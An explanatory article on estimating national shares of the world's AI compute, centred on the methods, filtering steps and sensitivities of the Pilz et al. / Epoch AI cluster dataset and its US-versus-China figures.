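# Where the world's AI supercomputers are, and how well public data can show it

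## What AI clusters are and what a national share of compute means

An AI cluster is a large group of specialized processors, installed together on one campus, that can train AI models or run them for users. The largest clusters cost billions of dollars and need as much electricity as a city. Compute means computing capacity, measured here as the peak rate at which a set of chips can do arithmetic. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of known AI compute and China 15% as of March 2025, using records that they thought covered only 10–20% of the world total. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI, gives a newer estimate on its page *Geopolitics of AI*. Starting from customs records, it estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The two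 estimates roughly agree on the size of the American lead, but both rely on partial data and they do not count quite the same thing.

### Chips, data centers and clusters

Training and running a neural network mostly involves multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices). An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor that does this quickly by carrying out many multiplications in parallel. Nvidia's H100 is the usual example. Others are Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. People still call Nvidia's chips GPUs (graphics processing units) because they descend from graphics cards. An H100 cost about $34,000 when it came out in 2022. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025.

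It is not always clear which machines count as AI clusters. Pilz and colleagues started with an existing catalog of AI hardware. For chips outside the catalog, they looked for support for the number formats common in AI training, dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication, fast memory, and a record of having trained a notable model. They were unsure about Sunway OceanLight, a Chinese machine whose more than 100,000 processors mainly do the work of ordinary computer processors. They included it because its chips can do 16-bit arithmetic and it was among the ten fastest machines of its time.

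A data center is a building, or group of buildings, that houses computers and their power supply and cooling. Data centers built for AI use much more power in a small space. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, that holds 72 chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly uses about 10 kilowatts. Fans cannot remove all the heat from an AI rack like Nvidia's, so operators run liquid through metal plates mounted on the equipment.

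An AI cluster is a set of AI chips housed in one building or in several on the same campus. A data center that holds only web servers therefore contains no AI cluster. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) also sets a minimum size. A cluster must have at least 1% of the theoretical performance of the largest one known when it began operating or, for clusters newer than 2024, the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. The leading cluster in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost an estimated $7 billion in hardware and needed about 300 megawatts of power.

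Pilz and colleagues call such systems "AI supercomputers". Epoch AI, which maintains their dataset, has since renamed it "GPU Clusters" and keeps the older term for clusters whose chips have fast enough network links to work together on demanding AI jobs. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* explains that owners build many clusters for work unrelated to AI, and that some lack the networking that the heaviest AI jobs need. A total drawn from such a list therefore covers all hardware in it that could do AI work, including some used for other purposes.

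### FLOP/s and number formats

The unit of speed is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. One operation is the multiplication or addition of two numbers. A chip has several speeds because it can handle numbers in several formats.

Computers store numbers as strings of bits (0s and 1s). A 32-bit number keeps about seven significant digits, a 16-bit number about three, and an 8-bit number about one. According to Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware*, more bits give more precision but take more storage and more work to process. Neural networks tolerate a good deal of rounding, and developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and even 4-bit ones. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed.

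The figures below, in trillions of FLOP/s, show the pattern for the main server version of the H100. The first column comes from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Number format | Speed Nvidia lists | Speed without sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (FP32) | 67 | 67 |
| Shortened 32-bit (TF32) | 989 | about 495 |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 1,979 | about 990 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 3,958 | about 1,980 |

Nvidia's listed speeds for the three lower rows assume sparsity, which means that half the entries in a matrix are zeros in a fixed pattern, so the chip can skip them and finish in half the time. Most AI work does not have this pattern, and both Pilz and colleagues and Epoch AI count the slower "dense" speed. Their figure for Colossus, 1.98 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s at 16-bit across 200,000 chips, comes to the dense speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s per chip. Using the advertised speed instead would make a cluster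 look twice as large as it is. The ordinary 32-bit speed is so much lower than the rest because the H100's matrix circuits do not handle that format.

All of these figures are theoretical peak speeds. Pilz and colleagues assumed that a training run achieves 40% of the peak when they calculated how large a machine it needs. Peak speed can also grow more slowly than the capacity for some kinds of useful work. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew by a factor of 4.6 while 8-bit compute grew by a factor of 2.6. If newer chips account for that gap, a comparison in FLOP/s understates the lead of whichever country has the newest chips, at least for running agents.

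### The H100-equivalent

Numbers like 10<sup>20</sup> mean little to most readers, so researchers often convert compute into H100-equivalents: the number of H100s that would match it. The usual formula, from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, is

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak dense 8-bit speed of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose the H100 as the unit because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and it compares chips on 8-bit operations because the major AI companies now use 8-bit numbers widely. It says other number formats would usually give similar ratios, since most chips speed up by a similar factor when the number of bits is halved.

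Older chips can be an exception. Summit, an American government machine from before the AI boom, has 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips, which reach their best speed at 16 bits. Pilz and colleagues list it at 3,492 H100-equivalents in a table that compares 16-bit speeds. Elsewhere in the paper, they define the unit as a machine's best speed in any of the three formats divided by the H100's 8-bit speed, which gives Summit only about 1,750. They warn that the unit is not standardized and gives only a general sense of scale. This matters most for a country whose stock includes many chips without a fast 8-bit mode.

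### Counting clusters, chips or compute

A country's share also depends on what one counts. Suppose only two countries have AI clusters. Country A has two clusters of 75,000 chips, with each chip equivalent to 1.6 H100s. Country B has six clusters of 25,000 chips, with each chip equivalent to 0.4 H100s.

| | Country A | Country B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 2 | 6 | 25% |
| AI chips | 150,000 | 150,000 | 50% |
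| H100-equivalents | 240,000 | 60,000 | 80% |

Country A is well behind, level or far ahead depending on the row, and every row is correct. The last row gives the compute-weighted share, which is a country's part of total compute. The 75% and 72% figures for the United States are shares of this kind. This share is the better guide to how much AI work a country's hardware could do. The number of clusters is the weakest guide, because it counts a small site and an enormous one equally. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that Huawei's AI data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the compute of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, so it would take about fourteen data centers like Huawei's to match Colossus 2.

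Counting chips is less misleading, but a country's share of chips can still differ widely from its share of compute. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's customs estimate, gave China about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute. The report attributed the difference to China's reliance on less powerful chips and to export controls, the mainly American rules on which chips companies may sell to which countries.

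### Hosting, ownership and use

Even a compute-weighted share needs a rule for deciding which country a chip belongs to. Suppose an American cloud company installs chips in Malaysia and rents them over the internet to a Chinese AI developer. The compute is Malaysian if counted by hosting (where the chips are), American if counted by ownership (where the owner is based), and Chinese if counted by use (who runs work on the chips). Such rentals are generally legal under current US rules, subject to some restrictions, and Epoch AI leaves them out of its estimate of chips smuggled into China. Pilz and colleagues assign clusters by hosting but caution that a cluster's location does not determine who owns it or who has access to it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by ownership, although most of the leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*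 describes a separate estimate of use. Liu and Turobov (2026) point out in *AI supply chain country report* that a government does not necessarily control an activity just because it takes place in the country or is run by a firm based there.

### Why governments want the figures, and why no census exists

Governments want to know national shares of compute mostly because they think they need compute to compete in AI. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) go further, arguing that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have a narrow window in which to pull ahead. Export controls create a more practical need, because a regulator who does not know where chips end up cannot tell whether the rules work. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, treats smuggling as large enough to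 undermine the controls. It assesses location verification, a set of methods that would help regulators work out where a chip is. If states ever agree to limits on AI, each will want to check that the others comply, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that knowing other countries' compute could make this easier.

No official body publishes a world census of AI clusters. Companies own about 80% of the compute that Pilz and colleagues recorded, and they have little reason to report it. Some announce a new system in a blog post but stay vague about how many they have and how large the biggest are, to avoid informing competitors. The closest thing to a public register is the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that began in 1993. Owners submit systems voluntarily, the test uses 64-bit arithmetic that AI work does not need, and Chinese owners stopped submitting in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny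 and American sanctions. Commercial analysts keep private databases for paying subscribers but usually do not disclose their methods. Pilz and colleagues propose that governments require companies to report their largest clusters and total infrastructure, because governments increasingly lack this information even about their own countries.

Official bodies also use the unofficial data. In February, the US Federal Reserve (2026) published a staff comparison based on Epoch AI's records of clusters. The staff told readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds, and left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they had too little information.

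At least one database now has better coverage than the 10–20% of early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its separate database of individual AI data centers covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because the world total is itself an estimate.

The total is also growing fast. The compute in the chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At that pace, chips sold in the latest twelve months make up roughly 60% of all the AI compute ever sold. A country's share can therefore change a lot in a year if it buys heavily or export controls shut it out, so a percentage is of little use without a date.

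## How the Pilz et al. dataset finds and records clusters

Before April 2025, the Top500 was the only major public source for comparing countries' supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues note that earlier studies of supercomputer trends relied on it exclusively. Because it is a poor guide to AI compute, they built their own list from whatever owners, journalists and researchers had published.

### The Top500 and the commercial databases

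The Top500 project publishes its ranking every June and November. Operators or manufacturers submit a machine's details and its score on Linpack, which measures how fast the machine solves a very large system of linear equations. The rules (TOP500, 2026) require about (2/3)*n*<sup>3</sup> operations for *n* equations, all in 64-bit arithmetic, and forbid finding a rough answer in a lower-precision format and then refining it. This keeps scores comparable across very different machines, but the scores don't reflect the speed of AI chips at 16 and 8 bits.

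Pilz and colleagues illustrate the problem with two machines that still rank in the top ten. Fugaku is a Japanese research machine with general-purpose Fujitsu processors and no GPUs. Eagle is part of Microsoft's cloud and runs on Nvidia H100s. Their speeds in FLOP/s are:

| | Eagle | Fugaku | Eagle ÷ Fugaku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linpack score (64-bit) | 5.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 4.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 1.3 |
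| 8-bit performance | 2.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 4.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 6.7 |

The American machine is nearly seven times as fast as the Japanese one for AI work, but their Linpack scores are similar, so adding up Linpack scores by country would count them as roughly equal.

Eagle is also unusual in being on the list. Most large cloud companies do not compete for a place, according to Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026). Running Linpack takes a cluster and its engineers away from paying work, and a cloud company gains little from the ranking.

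Chinese owners stopped submitting systems to the TOP500 list in 2022 (2023 according to Reuters) but have since resumed. In June 2026 LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen with Chinese-designed processors, entered the list in first place. Its Linpack score was about 20% higher than that of El Capitan, the American machine it displaced. But LineShine has no AI chips, and TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) ranks it fourth on a separate test that allows lower-precision arithmetic, where it ran at less than half of El Capitan's speed. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy researcher at the University of California, told Reuters that LineShine would not make the top five if the hyperscalers submitted their systems.

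China's return to the TOP500 is also small so far. TOP500 (2026) reported no other big Chinese system on the November 2026 list. The list did include at least one more Chinese newcomer, which ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) describes as a cloud platform owned by China Telecom that uses accelerators from the Chinese designer MetaX. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counts 18 Chinese systems on the list and 163 American ones. China therefore has under 4% of the entries and the United States about a third, both far from any serious estimate of their shares of AI compute.

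Commercial databases come closer to covering AI supercomputers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, and The Information, a technology news outlet, both track AI clusters, and the market research company Omdia tracks shipments of AI chips. Pilz and colleagues objected that these databases have secret sources and methods, describe the present market without following trends over many years, and may leave out government and university machines.

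### Searching the web

The dataset began with Google Alerts for the phrase "AI supercomputer" between June 2023 and August 2024. For the later, largely automatic main search, Pilz and colleagues divided January 2019 to March 2025 into consecutive 12-day windows and ran the same nine searches in each. A single search over all six years would probably have kept returning the same few famous machines. They kept up to 160 results per window, including 30 for "AI Supercomputer", 20 for "GPU Cluster" and 10 for "H100 Cluster". The roughly 30,000 results possible across about 188 windows yielded more than 20,000 different web pages.

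Pilz et al. also searched country by country for each year, with phrases such as "Albania AI supercomputer", which should have helped them find clusters in places the international technology press rarely covers. They did a lighter search for 2016 to 2018 to identify the world's top ten machines at the start of 2019.

A script then extracted the text of each page and sent it to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, with instructions to list the name of every AI cluster in the text and the number and type of its chips. If a cluster had no name, the model was to label it as unnamed and add any identifying details. After merging duplicates, the researchers had about 2,500 candidates. They used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for each candidate's location, owner, users, chips and construction dates.

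The researchers checked the candidates by hand and added those that met their definition. For more than 500 important entries, an Epoch AI staff member did a second check, focusing on outliers, clusters that were very large for their time, and most of the Chinese clusters. These checks should have caught most clusters that GPT-4o invented or garbled, but a cluster that the model missed would be left out unless it also turned up on another page or in another list.

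The search terms also favor Nvidia clusters. Three of the nine name an Nvidia chip (the V100, A100 or H100), and none names a chip from Google, AMD or Huawei. An article about a cluster of Google TPUs could still appear under a general phrase like "AI Supercomputer", but it had fewer chances to appear than an article about an Nvidia cluster.

### Adding clusters from existing lists

The researchers supplemented the search with lists that other people had compiled. Despite its faults, the Top500 was one of the most useful. They searched every edition from June 2014 to November 2024 for machines with AI chips. The list gives the number of accelerator cores (the small processing units inside the chips) but usually not the number of chips, so they calculated it by dividing the core count by the number of cores per chip. They tested this method on machines whose chip counts they already knew.

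Other entries came from Epoch AI's dataset of notable AI models, published results of MLPerf (a set of speed tests for AI hardware), a marketplace for renting GPUs, and newsletters. The most significant sources overall were the Top500, the model dataset, and company announcements. All three depend on someone choosing to publish, so a supercomputer at a government laboratory that wants recognition is much easier to find than one of a cloud company's many clusters.

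To find clusters in China, two Chinese-language analysts ran targeted searches, and the team also used published compilations. Pilz and colleagues do not name the compilations, and they removed the description of their Chinese search method from the paper, but researchers can ask them for it.

### What a record contains

Each record describes one cluster at one point in time, usually the date it began operating. Epoch AI's documentation uses the example of Frontier, a US government machine in Tennessee. According to its published description, Frontier has 9,408 nodes (separate computers within the machine), each with four AMD MI250X chips, for a total of 37,632 chips. Multiplying that total by the chip's peak 16-bit speed of about 383 trillion FLOP/s gives 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s for the whole machine, or 7,283 H100-equivalents.

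Few companies publish details this exact. Amazon, for instance, described some of its clusters as having "more than 4,000" A100s. In such cases Pilz and colleagues make an estimate and explain it in a notes field. When they know a site's power capacity but not its chips, they calculate its speed from the power capacity and the efficiency of the chips the owner most likely bought.

Dates are approximate too. The team usually records the date when a source first confirmed that a cluster was running, which they expect to be a few weeks to a few months after it started. With the leading cluster's performance doubling every nine months, this delay is enough to put some clusters in the wrong year but not to change the long-run trend.

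The documentation lists how complete each field is across 482 public records. Of these, 97% have a known country and 95% have a performance figure, so the fields needed to calculate national shares are among the most complete. Only 17% have an owner-reported power capacity, and only 6% have a reported cost. Most of the power and cost figures are calculated from chip counts.

### Which clusters qualify

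Pilz and colleagues set out to record systems that can support the training of large AI models. In practice, they included groups of AI chips on one campus with at least 1% of the leading cluster's performance. For this comparison, they used each cluster's highest speed in any of the 32-, 16- and 8-bit formats.

Under the 1% rule, the minimum size for inclusion rises as the largest cluster grows. In January 2019, when Summit led the world with 27,648 V100 chips, a new cluster needed about 280 V100s to qualify. By March 2025, when Colossus had 200,000 chips, it needed about 2,000 H100s. A cluster that qualified when it opened stays in the dataset even if it would now be too small, so a country's total can include old clusters that add little to it.

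They considered three other ways to draw the boundary around a cluster:

- **One building.** This would split up clusters whose owners have connected several buildings on the same campus.
- **A fixed distance**, such as two or five miles. The researchers did not know the precise location of most clusters, so they could not have applied it.
- **Any set of chips that can train a large model together, however far apart.** This is closest to what they wanted to measure, but it requires details of the network that owners almost never publish.

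The last option has become more relevant as developers have learned to spread a training run over several campuses. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both done so by the time of the paper, and the dataset treats each campus as a separate cluster. This greatly affects who appears to have the largest machine, but it affects national shares much less. Three linked campuses in Iowa add the same amount to the American total whether they count as one cluster or three, provided each is big enough to qualify.

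Poor networking does not disqualify a cluster from the dataset. Pilz and colleagues argue that an owner can upgrade the network for about 10–20% of the cluster's total cost, so a cluster with the right chips and a weak network is close to being useful for training.

### From 825 entries to 470

The full dataset had 825 entries at the time of the paper. Many were too small, too doubtful or not yet built, and Pilz and colleagues removed them in five steps before calculating any shares.

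| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | | 825 |
| Below the size threshold or otherwise outside the definition | 99 | 726 |
| Possible duplicates | 92 | 634 |
| Not clearly on one site | 36 | 598 |
| Low certainty | 15 | 583 |
| Planned, not yet operating | 113 | 470 |

Of the first 99, 85 were too small and the other 14 failed for other reasons, such as having chips that the researchers decided were not AI chips. The 15 low-certainty entries were rated below "Likely". The paper gives 36 entries for the third step, but elsewhere it lists 20 that may span several campuses and 8 that probably do, for a total of 28. The difference is too small to matter much.

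The second step, removing duplicates, is the most debatable. Two reports of "a Microsoft cluster with thousands of H100s" might describe the same cluster or two different ones. The researchers marked an entry as a possible duplicate if they saw more than a 25% chance that it was one (the later documentation says 20%). When two entries might match, they kept the one with more information. An entry can therefore be removed even though it is probably a separate cluster. The rule limits double counting but leaves out some real compute, probably mostly from owners who announce clusters without names or locations.

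The 113 planned clusters also had to be removed, because companies and governments often announce projects that arrive late, shrink or never open. Counting them would give countries with ambitious plans credit for hardware they do not have.

### Upgrades

Owners often expand a cluster after it opens. If the expansion raises performance by more than 20%, or replaces most of the chips, Epoch AI creates a new record and keeps the old one. Suppose a company opens a cluster with 10,000 chips and adds 5,000 of the same kind a year later. The dataset then has one record for 10,000 chips and another for 15,000. Adding the two records would give a total of 25,000 chips for a site that has 15,000.

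To avoid this, Epoch AI links the two records, and Pilz and colleagues drop the earlier one from their national totals once the later one is operating. People who download the data need to do the same, because the field that marks records for the standard analysis does not exclude superseded clusters or those that their owners have shut down. Of the 482 public records, 30 have a successor. A simple sum of the file would therefore overstate the compute in operation.

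### Why the Chinese entries are anonymous

The public version of the dataset hides the names of Chinese clusters, leaves out links to the sources, and rounds the numbers to one significant figure. Epoch AI says it does this to protect the sources. It was responding to reports that China had become less open as American think tanks paid more attention to its published information. Pilz and colleagues add that some Chinese websites disappeared or began serving malware after public reports cited them.

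Rounding can change a single entry by up to a third. A cluster with 14,900 chips appears as 10,000, and one with 15,000 appears as 20,000. The errors should largely cancel out over many clusters, but they may not if a few big clusters make up most of the total.

A bigger problem is that outsiders cannot check many of the entries. About 200 of the 482 public records have no owner, chip type or source link. Most of these are probably Chinese, since anonymization removes those details. Epoch AI may give trusted researchers the full data on request. Everyone else can trace American entries to a press release or news article but cannot check the Chinese ones.

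### What has happened since publication

Epoch AI renamed the dataset between late July and early September 2025. *AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) had described its contents as large facilities "for AI training and inference". Under the new name, Epoch AI described them as facilities "including those used for AI training and inference".

Epoch AI also stopped raising the size threshold for clusters newer than 2024, fixing it at 1,000 H100-equivalents, which was 1% of the leading cluster at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Colossus 2, the largest site of 2026, would reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which would have raised the threshold to 14,000 under the old 1% rule. The fixed threshold keeps many medium-sized clusters eligible that the old rule would have excluded, so the number of new clusters in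 2025 is not comparable with the number in 2023. Total compute is less affected because the additional clusters are small.

Epoch AI no longer maintains the dataset. It last updated the dataset on 13 March 2026, according to *AI data centers*, a page that lists its work on the subject. By 24 April, Epoch AI had marked the dataset as deprecated, meaning that it advises people to use something else. The data was still available to download in late November, but Epoch AI was directing visitors to its AI data centers database instead. The old page still says that major new clusters should appear within a month of their announcement, but readers can no longer rely on that.

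The replacement began in November 2025 as the Frontier Data Centers Hub, with 13 large American sites. Its researchers use satellite images and building permits to check how much of a site exists, whereas the GPU Clusters team relied mainly on public disclosures and media reports. By September 2026 it had grown to 86 sites, and Epoch AI was still updating it in late November. Its coverage is an estimated 46%, and it records far more compute than the older dataset, which had several hundred clusters. The older dataset is still useful for history, since 81 of the 470 clusters in the original analysis began operating before 2019.

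## From cluster records to country shares

Once each cluster has a country and a speed, calculating the national shares is mostly addition. Pilz and colleagues add up the peak 16-bit performance of the clusters operating in a country on a given date, then divide by the same sum for the world:

share of country *c* = total 16-bit FLOP/s of clusters operating in *c* ÷ total 16-bit FLOP/s of all operating clusters

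Both sums leave out superseded entries. Colossus, for example, has one entry for its first 100,000 chips and another for all 200,000, and counting both would raise the American share in March 2025 by about two percentage points.

Each record lists the country where the cluster is located, so the calculation shows what share of the recorded computing power each country hosts, not what share it owns. Summaries of the study confuse the two. In an article for Epoch AI, Pilz, Rahman and colleagues wrote in one place that the United States owned about 75% of the recorded computing power and in another that it hosted 75%. The workshop abstract by Pilz and colleagues also refers to ownership.

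The team chose 16-bit performance because developers changed number formats during the study period. Using each cluster's fastest format would have made a cluster with an 8-bit mode in 2021 look about twice as powerful as it was in practice, because few developers trained models in 8-bit then. But the 16-bit figures leave out the speed that companies have since gained by switching to 8-bit.

A cluster with no recorded 16-bit speed adds nothing to either sum. Epoch AI bases its chart of country shares on the 417 clusters with a known country, starting date and 16-bit speed. Its data file also lists a government-owned Chinese cluster from December 2023 with about 200,000 chips, but gives no speed for it. If those chips were as fast as the ones in Sunway OceanLight, the cluster would add about 6% to the Chinese total.

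### The shares from 2019 to 2025

At the start of 2019, the United States had about 70% of the recorded performance and China about 20%. China's share grew to about 40% by the start of 2022 and then fell. By March 2025, the United States had about 75% and China about 15%. Epoch AI's figures for May 2025 are 74.5% for the United States, 14.1% for China, 4.8% for the European Union, 1.8% for Norway, 1.4% for Japan and 3.5% for the rest of the world.

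Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether China's 2022 peak was real or came from their low coverage. The recorded world total was then so small that a few machines could have produced the peak. They had recorded 1.88 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s in China at the end of 2021. If that was 40% of the recorded total, the total was about 4.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, less than a quarter of what Colossus has now. Almost a third of the Chinese figure came from Sunway OceanLight, whose processors they had hesitated to count as AI chips. Without it, China's share would have been about 31%.

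China's share fell after 2022 because its recorded compute grew only about tenfold by March 2025, while the rest of the world's grew roughly 36-fold. China's recorded total rose by only about 20% in 2023, the first full year after the United States restricted exports of AI chips, and then more than tripled in 2024. The timing fits an effect of export controls, but the data would look the same if Chinese owners had announced fewer of their clusters in 2023.

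Shares for smaller countries are even less certain. Norway's 1.8% puts it ahead of Japan, but most of that comes from one commercial cluster of 16,384 H100s, and the person who entered it in the dataset was not fully confident that all the chips were in one place. In June 2025 Germany's Jupiter, a research machine with about 23,500 Nvidia chips, joined the list. Its 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s equals about 40% of the total recorded for the European Union in March.

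### The American lead in two units

Pilz and colleagues give the March 2025 totals in both 16-bit FLOP/s and H100-equivalents. The last column below, calculated from their figures, compares the clusters' total speed in their fastest formats with their total speed at 16 bits.

| | 16-bit FLOP/s | H100-equivalents | Fastest format ÷ 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 850,000 | 1.85 |
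| China | 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 110,000 | 1.15 |
| European Union | 5.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 50,000 | 1.77 |
| United States ÷ China | 4.8 | 7.7 | |

The American total is 4.8 times China's in one unit and 7.7 times in the other. The text of the paper gives a third figure, "almost 9 times". Rounding does not explain the difference, because if 850,000 and 110,000 are both rounded to the nearest 10,000, the ratio could be at most about 8.1.

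The difference between 4.8 and 7.7 comes from the number formats. The H100-equivalents here use each cluster's fastest format, so a cluster of H100s is counted at its 8-bit speed, which is twice its 16-bit speed. A cluster with no recorded 8-bit speed therefore counts for half as much relative to the H100s as it would in a 16-bit comparison.

In Epoch AI's table, an anonymous Chinese cluster from October 2024 is about twice as large as Microsoft's Eagle in 16-bit FLOP/s but about the same size in H100-equivalents. Eagle has 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s at 16 bits and 2.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> at 8 bits, which makes it 14,400 H100-equivalents. The Chinese cluster has about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> at 16 bits and no 8-bit figure, which works out at about 15,000 H100-equivalents.

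Some chips lack a faster 8-bit mode, but missing information also contributes to the gap. Chinese announcements often give a total speed without naming the chip or the number format, so the researchers have only one number to enter. According to Epoch AI's documentation, 92% of the public records have a 16-bit speed and only 49% have an 8-bit one. If a Chinese cluster has an 8-bit mode that nobody reported, its H100-equivalent figure is too low. Conversely, if an owner announced an 8-bit speed without specifying the format, anyone who took it for a 16-bit speed would make the cluster look twice as large as it is.

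The 16-bit ratio is probably safer because its records are more complete. The choice of ratio also affects the headline shares, even when the list of clusters stays the same. If countries outside the United States, China and the European Union had about 50,000 H100-equivalents between them, roughly the number implied by their 16-bit total, the American share would be about 80% and China's about 10%.

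In either unit, the totals are small by current standards. The recorded clusters add up to a little over a million H100-equivalents. By January 2026, Epoch AI put world capacity at more than 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The difference is due partly to growth and partly to hardware that the older dataset never recorded.

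### How much a few entries matter

Colossus alone has about 2.0 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, slightly more than all the recorded Chinese clusters together. If the American total of 9.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> is 75% of the world total, the world has about 12.1 × 10<sup>20</sup>. Removing Colossus gives:

| | US total | World total | US share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Colossus | 9.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 12.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 75% | 16% |
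| Without Colossus | 7.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 10.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 70% | 19% |

China starts at 16% here instead of 15% because the published totals and shares are rounded. The shares also depend on the date of the calculation. Colossus's second 100,000 chips entered the count on 18 February 2025, less than two weeks before the 1 March cutoff, although some evidence suggests they were running by early December. Without them, the American share would have been about 73%.

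Colossus and the next four largest American clusters in the public table account for more than half of the American total, and the evidence for two of those four is thin. One is a site in Goodyear, Arizona, that Microsoft built for OpenAI. Its figure of 100,000 H100s comes from an outside analyst's estimate of the chips in each building and satellite images of how many buildings were finished. The other is an Oracle cluster of 65,536 H200s, an updated version of the H100. Oracle announced that clusters of up to this size were available, which may have meant only that it could build one. Removing both would lower the American share to about 71%.

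The rule that a cluster must stand on one site has a larger effect, mainly on China. Chinese sources sometimes report a single total for a computing zone with several campuses, and the researchers leave such entries out of the shares. Epoch AI's table contains four large Chinese entries from 2024 that fail the one-site test and are not marked as duplicates. Together they have about 1.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, equal to two-thirds of the Chinese total. The three largest American entries that fail this test together have about 0.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, equal to 8% of the American total.

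Restoring all seven would give the United States about 69% and China about 23%. This probably overstates China's share, because a regional total may include sites that are too small to qualify or that have their own entries elsewhere in the table. The Chinese figures in the public file are also rounded to one digit. Even so, the 15% figure depends heavily on how the researchers treat a few large, vaguely described projects. The United States is far ahead in all of these calculations.

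### The shift from public to private ownership

Pilz and colleagues attribute the American lead mainly to a change in who builds AI clusters. They call a cluster private if a company owns it and public if a government or university does. A cluster is mixed if both kinds of owner share it, or if a government paid for more than a quarter of a private project. Private clusters had less than 40% of the recorded performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. The real shift may have been larger, since companies are less likely than governments to publish details of their machines.

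In 2019, the largest clusters were American government machines such as Summit and Sierra, built for many kinds of scientific research. Companies then began to train models they could sell, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and the model behind GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. These products attracted investment, which paid for larger clusters and better models, and those models attracted more investment. The performance of the leading company-owned clusters grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for the leading public ones. Over six years, those rates compound to about 390-fold and 47-fold growth.

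By March 2025 El Capitan, the largest public-sector machine, had 22% of Colossus's performance. It cost about $600 million, less than a tenth of Colossus's estimated cost. Governments tend to build only a few machines for research, while a large technology company may build dozens because it must run its models for millions of users.

Most of the companies that could spend this much were American. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 68% of the global cloud market in 2019, so they already had customers and experience running large data centers. American companies also helped develop 338 of the 476 notable AI models in Epoch AI's records and trained 18 of the 25 largest. The United Kingdom, Germany and Japan had been prominent in publicly funded supercomputing, but none had companies building AI clusters on the American scale, and all three now have marginal shares.

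This account explains the current American share better than it explains how the lead began. The United States already had about 70% in 2019, when governments and universities still owned most of the recorded compute. The rise to 75% is no larger than the effect of Colossus alone, so it is weak evidence of a trend. The United States kept its lead even though about 96% of the performance recorded in March 2025 had appeared since the start of 2022, and companies owned most of it.

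Pilz and colleagues expected the United States to stay ahead for at least six more years, partly because it also dominates the design of AI chips and can restrict their export. They thought three things could weaken its position: a US electricity shortage, state-backed projects in countries such as France and Saudi Arabia, and Chinese investment in domestic chips and data centers.

### Peak speed and useful work

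All of these shares compare theoretical peak speeds, which are an imperfect guide to how much AI work a country's clusters can do. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results. If the network between them is slow, they spend part of their time waiting, and the run takes longer than the peak speed would suggest. The dataset counts a poorly connected cluster at the same speed as a well-connected one with the same chips.

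Software also affects how much of the peak speed a developer can use. AMD's MI300X has a peak speed about 1.3 times that of an H100, so the dataset counts 10,000 of them as about 13,000 H100-equivalents. But SemiAnalysis tested the two chips and judged the MI300X less useful for large-scale training because its software was less mature. Pilz and colleagues expect a similar problem with Chinese chips, which lack an equivalent of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its chips. If they are right, peak speeds overstate how much training China can do on domestic hardware.

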